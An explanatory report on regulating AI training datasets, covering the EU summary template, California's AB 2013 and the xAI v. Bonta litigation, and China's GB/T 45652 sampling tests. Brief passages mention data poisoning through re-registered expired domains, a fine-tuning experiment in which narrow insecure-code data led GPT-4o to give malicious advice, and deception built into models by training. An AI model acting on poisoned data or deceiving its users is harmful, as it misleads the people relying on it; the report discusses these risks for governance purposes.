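# Regulating AI training datasets separately from the models trained on them

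## What it means to regulate a dataset rather than a model

A training dataset is an identifiable collection of material that a developer uses to adjust an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The material can be web pages, books, computer code, pictures, worked answers to questions, or records of which answers people preferred. Most AI law applies to the finished model, the company that built it, or a particular use, rather than to the dataset. A dataset-level rule is a legal duty or standard that a dataset can meet or breach regardless of what the resulting model does. For example, if a law forbids training on stolen medical records, a developer who trains on them breaks it even if the model is harmless and never reproduces any of their text.

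Dataset rules are attractive because an inspector can apply them before anyone has paid for training. But data is very easy to copy, relabel and hide. How much this matters depends on which data the rule covers and who holds it.

### How data becomes a model

Developers train a language model in phases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which each phase may use a new dataset and a new loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The developer first collects data by downloading web pages in bulk, adding ready-made public collections, and buying or licensing the rest. Cleaning software then converts everything to plain text, deletes duplicate web addresses and documents, and drops material that fails a quality or safety test. Removing chosen material before training is called data filtering.

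Pretraining follows, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large, mostly general collection and adjusts its parameters when it is wrong. Many developers then continue training on a smaller and better mixture, a stage that *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) surveys. Fine-tuning data is smaller again and contains examples of the task or style the developer wants the model to imitate. Preference data usually comes last. People or other models judge which of two or more answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

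The datasets used at different training stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for mid-training and 45 billion for all later stages, or about 23.7 terabytes, 600 gigabytes and 180 gigabytes of files. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 2,152,112 items in one of Olmo's fine-tuning sets and 259,922 pairs in its companion preference set. Nobody can read an entire pretraining collection, but a team of reviewers could at least sample a preference set heavily, so a single inspection rule is unlikely to suit both.

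Several parties hold the data before a model is trained on it. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) distinguishes the creators of data, the hosts who store it, the aggregators who define a collection, and the users who train on it. Creators, such as writers, photographers and programmers, often don't know that their work is in a dataset. The host may not know either, since some aggregators of web-scale data publish only a list of links. Vendors sell finished or made-to-order data. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds the intermediaries between vendors and the developer, such as firms with automated labelling tools. The developer assembles the final mixture and may be the only party able to examine all of it.

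The trade in data gives some idea of who controls it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) maps 78 deals. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google for $60 million a year, and Mercor, which connects AI laboratories with specialists who write new training material, has $450 million in annual recurring revenue. In 17 of 24 major deals, the money went only to intermediaries and not to the people who made the material. The record of a dataset's provenance, meaning where the data came from, on what terms, and what has been done to it since, therefore has to stay with the data as it passes between several organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) publicly maps these organisations and the flows of data between them, which a regulator could use as a starting point.

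Developers are also becoming producers of data. In interviews for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), practitioners described using auxiliary models in nearly every stage of development to generate the text and labels that people used to supply.

### Three kinds of rule and four instruments

Some rules about training data set conditions on the dataset itself, while others govern how people handle data. China requires that training data come from lawful sources, as Singhal notes in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), and one can in principle check this without running a model. The Australian government's AI technical standard, which Sheh and Geappen describe, instead asks for processes to manage the data supply chain, with criteria including traceability and cybersecurity. An organisation could follow all of these processes and still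 end up with a bad dataset.

Some rules regulate the model but also refer to its data. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. This duty comes from supplying the model, so merely storing the same data does not trigger it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers a mixed design in which a company that trains on more than a set amount of data, or on especially sensitive kinds, must report it to the government, and the resulting model must then be evaluated.

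Four instruments recur in all this:

- Disclosure means that the holder tells the public or an authority what a dataset contains and where it came from.
- A data audit is an examination of a dataset and its records against stated criteria, by the holder or by an outsider.
- Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that a dataset, or the process behind it, meets a standard.
- An access licence is permission from an authority to hold or use a restricted dataset. A copyright licence is a separate matter: it comes from a rights holder or from statute, and permits copying or use of protected works.

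The ways of regulating a dataset require different amounts of trust. With disclosure alone, the authority has to take the holder's word. An outside audit requires someone with the right to open the files, and a certificate is about as reliable as the audit behind it. Under an access licence, holding the data without permission is already a breach, so the authority can act before anyone trains a model on it.

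### The proposal of Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur

Legal work on data has mostly focused on how data harms people directly, through privacy breaches, copyright infringement or discrimination. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) examines how control over data could help govern the most capable models. It is the fullest general proposal so far, and it spreads duties along the whole supply chain.

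Producers would plant canary tokens, which are strings that nobody would write by chance. If a model later completes such a string, or assigns it a suspiciously high probability, the producer has evidence that the model was trained on the material. Developers would have to filter malicious content out of their data before training. People cannot review billions of items, so software has to do most of the filtering. Gupta, Walker, Corona and colleagues (2024) point in *Data-Centric AI Governance* to classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard, which, unlike a list of banned words, can judge an item in context. Developers and vendors would report on their datasets to a third-party evaluator. Holders would secure their datasets and the algorithms that generate data against theft. Vendors would check who their customers are, much as banks do.

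The mechanisms can partly make up for one another's failures. A producer's canary, for example, may still expose a developer who misreports a dataset to the evaluator. But the proposal does not settle who the evaluator is. It is a third party in the main list and a government auditor later on. The difference is important because a government auditor can have the power to compel access, whereas a private evaluator would need a contract to get it.

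Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge the obstacles to regulating data. Data is non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves just as much for everyone else, so a thief can copy a dataset without anything going missing. It is also hard to exclude others from using data, and copying it costs almost nothing. Hiding it is easy too, since all the data used to train Olmo 3 after mid-training would fit on a portable drive. *DIPBox* (2026) describes a case on public platforms in which someone appears to have repackaged a dataset whose licence restricted derivatives and commercial use into four others, with exact overlap of between 49% and 100%.

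Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that a buyer cannot judge data without examining it, and whoever examines it can copy it, which is a problem for audits in particular. They also found that legal status (consent, copyright clearance) often stays uncertain even after investigation. However, they treat data as partly excludable, since websites increasingly restrict automated collection.

Synthetic data may be the worst obstacle. A developer who generates a substitute for restricted material does not need a vendor, who could check the developer's identity, and no outside producer has had the chance to plant a canary in the data. Thakur and Hausenloy revisit this problem in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* and concede that synthetic data may undermine governance of both data and computing power. They propose using synthetic data as a remedy, for example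 in adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile inputs so that it learns to withstand them. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) suggests that an auditor of synthetic data should examine the assumptions about reality that went into producing it, which matter at least as much as its link to collected data.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* is less enthusiastic about regulating datasets. It expects that data will probably not be the main obstacle to frontier progress, and that controlling data will give regulators leverage mainly in specific domains where a few key sources are hard to replace. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer narrow rules on dangerous or scarce datasets over general control of web text. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) instead treats categories of data as assets that carry risk, which an institution would allocate and a supervisor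 would review, roughly as in finance.

Singhal's proposal to "govern the data before the model" is the most direct successor, and it pairs data rules with monitoring of computing power. Monitoring chips shows that training took place, but not what data was used. Canaries and statistical tests can then give auditors evidence about the content that does not depend on the developer's word, and breaches would be handled through national oversight and licensing. However, monitoring for frontier-scale training would miss Singhal's leading example of dangerous data, because the fine-tuning involved takes very little computing power. In that experiment, fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure code led it to give malicious advice on unrelated questions.

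Good governance of a dataset may not extend to the model trained on it. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) describes a dataset that the Serpentine gallery in London built with 15 British choirs, with a data steward and proper consent to training. The choirs still have no say in who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition closes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites experiments that extracted memorised training text from GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and concludes that a model is partly a container of data. A rule that applies only to the dataset does not cover the text that remains in the model after training.

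### The rival targets

Computing power has the strongest practical case as a target for regulation, because frontier training needs many specialised chips, which a regulator can detect, count and withhold. Lawmakers have mostly used it as a threshold. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the EU sets its threshold at 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, object that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the Californian threshold while outperforming many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also ask whether computing power spent on generating synthetic data should count, which has no obvious answer. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that the advantage of very large models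 will shrink, so limits on computing power may not keep strong capabilities scarce. It lists data among the possible new targets for regulation.

Regulating the model allows regulators to test the system that will act. Model-level evaluation, which tests a trained model's abilities and behaviour, can catch effects that nobody would have guessed from the data. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts do not yet agree on which properties are dangerous, and that a law triggered by dangerous properties would reward developers for not looking for them. *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* adds that capability increasingly comes from outside the base model, through extra computation when the model answers and the software around it. This is a weakness of rules on training data as well as rules on models.

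Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company, and their sample wording places duties on any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Companies change more slowly than models do, and a duty on the company can also cover risks such as algorithm theft and sabotage by staff. In one of their examples, a firm keeps non-public information about biological threats out of its strongest model but not out of a weaker one, and the danger could come from the two models working together. A company-wide duty would cover that case, but not a small laboratory with a dangerous dataset and a modest budget.

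The case for regulating use is that harm depends on setting. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, observe that a small model in a sensitive domain can do more damage than a huge one confined to a research laboratory. Yet they would judge whether a model suits its setting largely by its training data, and they want developers to disclose the data's subject coverage, provenance and age, with auditors to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that users can detect deception built into a model by training. They also warn of overreach. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment.

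None of these authors insists on a single target. Frazier and Reddie would still use computing thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny of data, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave some room for rules on models and uses. American states have so far leaned towards duties on developers; the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three with statutes on frontier safety frameworks, in which developers say how they will manage severe risks. The best reason to regulate datasets as well comes from Gupta and colleagues, who argue that a model with the right data can match or beat a larger one. Size thresholds, whether measured in chips or dollars, can easily miss such a model.

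### Which version is the regulated object

A rule on a dataset must specify whether it covers everything the developer holds, what remains after cleaning, or only the data used in training. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a training run that used 210 billion tokens from a corpus of about 2.28 trillion, or roughly 9%. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists sources that the model's developers had enumerated but left out of training altogether. A developer that holds a banned file but never trains on it would break a rule on possession but not a rule on training. An inspector who sampled the 2.28-trillion-token corpus would mostly read text that had no effect on the model.

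Datasets also change after someone has inspected them. When an aggregator publishes only links, the linked pages can vanish or their owners can rewrite them, so two developers who download the "same" dataset a year apart may train on different text. Sheh and Geappen describe an attack in which someone re-registers an expired web domain and fills it with new content. This is a form of data poisoning, which means planting material to make the trained model misbehave. A continuous feed is even harder to inspect because it is never finished.

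The Research Data Alliance, a standards body, counts any alteration to a dataset as a new version, according to *Relationships are Complicated!* (2024). If a certification scheme adopted that definition, deleting a single record would void the holder's certificate. A loose definition would let the holder replace much of the dataset under the old name. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) warns that researchers use differing versions interchangeably when nobody has numbered them. The maintainers of *SURGE* (2026), a dataset of social media posts, number each release and publish a log of removal requests. Deletions take effect only at the next release, so a post that a user deletes stays in the current release until then.

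A dataset can also become inaccurate without anyone changing it. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked a fixed revision of EurlexResources, a public collection of EU legal texts, against the EU's corrections to those texts. Of the 2,082 corrections that the search could test, 1,989 were missing and the original error remained. The French text of one directive, for example, requires employers to keep records for at least one year, but the corrected minimum is two. Gracia rewrote the search rule after it failed a first check, so the exact share should be treated cautiously, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. For a certificate to be meaningful, a regulator has to tie it to a named revision, perhaps with a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, and specify which later events require the holder to have the data rechecked.

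## Publishing what a model was trained on

The EU and California both require AI developers to publish a description of their training data, but not the data itself or a list of the works in it. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Providers must use a form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) lists the topics the description must cover but lets developers choose the format.

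### The EU form

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, dated 24 July 2025, contains the form for this summary. Providers must cover data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning and preference data. Open-source models are not exempt.

The form has three parts, starting with general information. The provider names itself, its model and any existing model it modified, and gives the date its model entered the EU market. It ticks the kinds of material it used (text, images, audio, video) and a size band for each. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band is so wide that it would cover both Olmo 3, which was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, and a model trained on 2 billion. The provider also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives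 the date when data was last collected.

The second part covers data sources, and how much a provider has to reveal depends on the source:

- For public datasets, the provider names and links to each "large" one, meaning any that exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind used in training. A general description is enough for the rest.
- For data licensed from rights holders, the provider states only that it has such licences and what kinds of material they cover.
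- For other private datasets, it gives names if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- For web pages it scraped itself, it names its crawlers (the programs that collect pages) and describes their purpose and behaviour, the collection period and the types of site. It also lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
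- For user data, it states whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describes those services.
- For synthetic data, it names the models that generated the material if they are on the market, and describes any others.
- For everything else, including answers that people labelled or ranked, it writes a short narrative.

In the last part, on data processing, providers describe how they remove illegal content and how they respect opt-outs from text and data mining, which EU copyright law lets rights holders declare.

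The 3% rule means that a provider never has to name more than 33 public text datasets. It also favours large datasets over small ones. If all of Olmo 3's data counted as public datasets, the 150 billion mid-training tokens would make up about 2.4% of the total and the 45 billion tokens used later about 0.7%. The developers would not have to name either, even though the later data most directly shapes how the model behaves.

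Another gap concerns Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. The form treats it as a public dataset, so the domain list does not cover it. A developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl could name the archive, link to it and list no domains.

The European Commission requires little detail about licensed data because, it says, the rights holders signed the contracts and already know about them. It lets providers keep the exact mixture of sources confidential to protect trade secrets. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether any particular work was in the training data. Owners of sites below the top 10% can ask the provider about their sites, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer.

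The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warns that providers might present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline.

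### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover. Four concern the data's origins: who the sources or owners are, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when it was collected, and when the developer first used it. Six concern its content: the number of data points, their types, and whether the data includes intellectual property, personal information, aggregate consumer information or synthetic material. The other two concern purpose: how the datasets serve the system's intended use, and what cleaning the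 developer did and why.

California's law requires some disclosures that the EU does not, such as the date of first use. But it does not require a list of domains, as the EU does, or define how detailed a high-level summary must be. The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, for flying aircraft, or for national security and defence on behalf of federal bodies. It does not exempt small companies.

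The law also contains no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, probably at the attorney general's discretion. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to enforce the law.

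### What developers have published

In January 2026, five months after the EU duty began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries from the largest developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI) and found none. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), reports four summaries from smaller developers. It also scores a file that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model. The file resembled the EU form, but Microsoft had not labelled it as a public summary.

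The researchers divided the form into 242 metrics, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. An evaluator scored each metric 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted it by importance, and a colleague checked the result. The transparency score combined clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score combined accessibility and comprehension.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
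|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Most of the faults were easy to fix. Hugging Face left out a field on synthetic data and put the answer in the next one. SpeakLeash sent readers to outside papers for details of its public datasets, and Bria AI gave no contact details for the company itself. Microsoft's file was much worse. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft replied that it follows all relevant laws on personal information, and it omitted the section on user data.

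These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form. The evaluators worked from the documents, not the datasets, so a false but well-written summary could score highly. The scores also depend on how much a provider has to explain. For example, Bria AI trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires very little. Still, Apertus's grades show that the Swiss AI Initiative, which has far fewer resources than Google, was able to complete the form properly.

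By August the large developers had begun to comply. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the same research group, counted 39 summaries, scored 38, and estimated that about 20 more were overdue. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had earlier suggested that providers were buying time, each waiting for another to publish first. The jump from four labelled summaries to 39 as enforcement began fits that explanation. The threat of fines seems to have led providers to publish, but the summaries were not good. The Lab's average grade was mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

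No provider said which websites it crawls, which is the most serious omission. The form's domain list is where a publisher could most easily look for its own site. Reddit, for instance, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. Most providers named Common Crawl but not the release they used. Common Crawl periodically publishes a new collection of pages, so nobody can work out which pages a developer took without knowing the release.

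The AI Accountability Lab also found differences between companies:

- OpenAI put its summary on a general help page. It covered GPT 5.6 Luna but not GPT 5.6 Sol, which may be lawful if Sol is built on Luna.
- Google issued one document for a whole family of models, despite significant differences in how it had trained them.
- Anthropic and Mistral published a separate summary for each model. But Anthropic was vague about collection dates, and Mistral did not identify its crawlers.
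- Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did.
- xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.
- Among Chinese developers, the lab found a summary only from MiniMax.

The Californian disclosures are vaguer. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's statement groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI dates the start of collection to about 2018. xAI also named only broad groups. Sokhansanj describes Anthropic's disclosure as high-level and OpenAI's as especially general. A novelist could not learn from any of these disclosures whether a particular book was in the training data.

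### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler, who represents providers, gives a first-hand account in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests showed that the office expected providers to have their documentation ready and to have either joined the voluntary code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, also got questions under Article 55, which covers assessing and reducing that risk.

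It is unclear whether the office asked about training data, but it could have. The European Commission's *Article 91* page describes a general power to request documents and information from these providers. Lawyers are preparing clients for such questions. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), for example, advises providers to make sure that their training summaries are complete, current and consistent with their other documents. But the August requests do not show that anyone has compared a published summary with a dataset.

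### xAI v. Bonta

In the United States, the main threat to mandatory disclosure is a constitutional challenge. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company published a limited disclosure the next day and argued that full compliance would require more.

xAI's trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The company argues that its datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public", as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes the complaint. It also argues that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the wording is unconstitutionally vague. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case.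 To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Bernal found xAI's trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap, and it never alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) records that Bernal accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, so a more specific complaint might do better.

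The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Courts apply strict scrutiny to many laws that compel speech, requiring the state to show a compelling interest and a rule written narrowly to serve it. Bernal held that strict scrutiny does not apply to AB 2013 because the law probably concerns commercial speech, since it gives people information about products they may buy or use. That left two tests that are easier for the state to meet. The *Zauderer* test gives the state wide freedom to require purely factual and uncontroversial statements. Bernal chose the tougher *Central Hudson* test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary.

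xAI argued that consumers would get nothing from the disclosures. Bernal replied that this "strains credulity", since someone might want to know, for example, whether a model had learned from medical data. Nor did Bernal find anything in the statute to support xAI's suggestion that California wanted to influence what its models say. But the order also states that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, and that further evidence might show high-level summaries to be of little use to consumers.

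On vagueness, Bernal held that the twelve topics make "high-level summary" clear enough, and noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint. The order did not decide whether data used in "development" includes more than data used in "training".

Sokhansanj points out that if the attorney general accepts disclosures as general as OpenAI's, xAI can hardly argue that compliance destroys trade secrets. Accepting them would make the law easier to defend, but the disclosures would reveal very little. If California demands more detail, the trade-secret claim gets stronger, especially for models that companies released before the law existed. SB 53, another California AI law, avoids part of this problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from their disclosures.

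xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its description of the ruling as "flawed from top to bottom". According to Popular AI, xAI again asks for strict scrutiny and argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to reveal.

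The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported the state in a brief filed on 22 July 2026. The Institute argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, and that under this standard the state's law does not unduly burden xAI's speech (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

A 2024 decision by the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, may help xAI. According to Lawfare, the court blocked a California law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation under categories chosen by the state. Collection dates and dataset sizes are much less contentious than content moderation, so the comparison seems weak for most of the twelve topics. The decision could matter more if California used the open-ended wording of its training data law to demand further information.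 At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where that power ends. The Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November. The lower court has paused its proceedings, and developers must still comply with the law.

### Whether a coarse list helps anyone

Will Orr raises a more basic objection in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026). Orr argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why someone put it there, and that those reasons determine whose data gets used and whose interests get protected. For example, developers do not explain how their web crawlers find pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites that belong to institutions. Orr adds that dataset documentation tends to turn a series of improvised decisions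 into a neat story. On this view, more detailed lists would not fix the problem.

Both laws do require some reasons. California requires developers to explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. The EU form requires a provider that used only part of a large public dataset to describe how it selected that part. The weak answers so far may reflect weak enforcement as much as badly chosen questions. But Orr is right that neither law requires developers to disclose the decisions that matter most to someone studying bias. Two developers could list identical sources, sample them in very different proportions, and end up with quite different models.

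Rights holders need simpler information. An illustrator may want to know whether a company copied a drawing without much caring why. In Popular AI's example, a summary might give the illustrator a dataset and a collection period to check. If the dataset is public, the illustrator can search it. Knowing a crawler's name would let a website owner block it in future, and knowing the exact Common Crawl release would let a researcher examine the pages the developer started from. A coarse list can serve all these purposes if it includes such details. Most current summaries are not specific enough, so the case for coarse lists remains largely untested.

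Orr also notes that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to stay vague, since an exact list could become evidence against them. Some American legislators want to require disclosure anyway. California's AB 412 would make developers identify and disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025) reported that the bill would not advance that year, but legislators were considering it again in June 2026. The TRAIN Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would also require developers to disclose their use of copyrighted material.

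Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the information AB 412 requires often does not exist. The criticism is fair for a rule about works, because a web page rarely comes with a reliable record of who owns its text and pictures. It is much weaker against the EU's domain list, because a crawler needs a page's address to fetch it.

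## Inspecting data by sample: China's national standard

The EU and California require developers to describe their training data, but neither requires anyone to check the description against the data. China has published numerical tests for the data itself in GB/T 45652-2025, a national standard on the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued it in April 2025 as *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The drafters included universities, state cybersecurity bodies, and developers that would have to pass the tests, among them Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei Cloud.

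The standard takes several definitions from a companion, GB/T 45654-2025, published as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The companion covers generative AI services as a whole, including the finished model.

### The inspection, step by step

An inspector starts with the sources. The developer must assess each source when collecting from it and check a sample again before training. If more than 5% of a source's content is illegal or harmful, the developer may not use it. The inspector samples at least 10% of the developer's records of these assessments, rather than repeating them, and checks what the developer did about any source over the limit.

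The next check is on provenance. For a web page, the developer must record the address. For a dataset from another organisation, it must record the name and supplier and keep the contract or licence. For material from its own users, it must keep a record of their permission. Each item must carry its source as metadata, and the inspector checks for this in at least 1,000 items from each type of source. These records are much more detailed than the EU's list of the top 10% of domains, but the developer only has to show them to an inspector, not to the public.

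Each type of data, such as code, images or text in one language, must come from at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of it, so a developer could take 99% from one source and 1% from another. The rule is also unclear about what counts as a source. GB/T 45654 counts a single web domain as one, but if every domain had to supply 1% of the text, a developer could use no more than 100 domains. The instructions for inspectors refer to each *kind* of source, which probably means websites, other organisations and users. That reading would make the rule workable for web text.

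A developer that uses foreign data must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same training batch. Foreign data means any data from outside mainland China, so it includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Neither standard gives a ratio, and an inspector can do little more than confirm that the developer recorded the mixture.

The developer must then filter all the data before training, with keywords, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) or human spot checks. The remaining tests apply to the content:

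- The inspector draws at least 1,000 items from the processed data. None may contain illegal or harmful information, unless the developer has recorded the item and kept it out of training.
- People read at least 4,000 items drawn at random from all the training data, and at least 96% must be clean.
- Software scans at least 10% of the training data, and at least 98% of that must be clean.

A dataset that fails any of these tests does not comply. Some other checks are optional, including whether the developer can find and remove poisoned data.

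The 1,000-item test, read literally, is far stricter than the 4,000-item one. A corpus that is 1% harmful will almost certainly pass the larger test, which allows 4%. But a sample of 1,000 items from the same corpus would contain about ten harmful ones, and the chance of drawing none is about 0.004%. Whether the corpus passes the smaller test therefore depends on the exception for recorded items. The test would be almost meaningless if an inspector let the developer log and remove the ten items on the spot, but most collections of web text would probably fail if the inspector refused.

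### What counts as harmful

GB/T 45652 takes its definition of illegal and harmful information from an appendix to GB/T 45654, which lists 29 relevant risks in four groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information. The last is a general category for anything else the law prohibits.
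- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including defamation and breaches of privacy.

The appendix adds two more for specialised services such as medical information, where inaccurate or useless content also counts as a risk.

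Some of this is political censorship. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the data standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024). CSET notes in its introduction that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that shows China in an unflattering light. A dataset's score of 96% therefore partly measures political conformity. Another country could keep the sampling method and substitute its own list of harms.

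The list is less specific about some dangers that worry AI safety researchers. It has no heading for instructions on making weapons, for example, so an inspector would have to put them under national security, physical harm or the general category.

Many of the listed harms are also hard to see. A reviewer can recognise pornography, but usually cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to its use, or from an article whether the developer had permission to copy it. People checking 4,000 items by hand will probably miss many of these violations and so overstate the clean rate.

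### How a recommended standard gets its force

Standards with the prefix GB/T are formally recommended rather than mandatory, and PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)* lists the companion standard as recommended. Both standards matter in practice because of China's filing system for AI services.

In *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide from the law firm JT&N, Zhu and Lü (2026) explain how filing works. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that offers its own model must file the service with the authorities and explain, among other things, where the model came from, what data it was trained on and how the company controls risks. A company that only builds an application on a filed model instead registers the application with the local internet regulator. By 30 April 2026, companies had filed 868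 services and registered 530 applications or functions.

GB/T 45654 is meant to support filing, registration and testing, and it refers readers to GB/T 45652 for more on pretraining and fine-tuning data. It repeats the main data tests, with a separate sample of 4,000 for each type of material, such as text or images. A developer that ignored these tests would presumably have trouble explaining its data when it filed. GB/T 45654 also requires a test of the model. Inspectors ask it at least 1,000 questions chosen to provoke harmful answers, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of harmful content.

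The data tests don't require looking at a model, but the duty to file comes from offering a service. Zhu and Lü note that the measures do not cover research and development or internal use if the company offers nothing to the public. Someone who compiles a harmful dataset but never launches a service does not have to file. The EU's disclosure duty has a similar limit.

Developers may assess their own data under GB/T 45652, or a third party may do it. The standard sets no qualifications for the third party. It also does not specify who must draw the sample, or whether a developer whose data fails may draw another.

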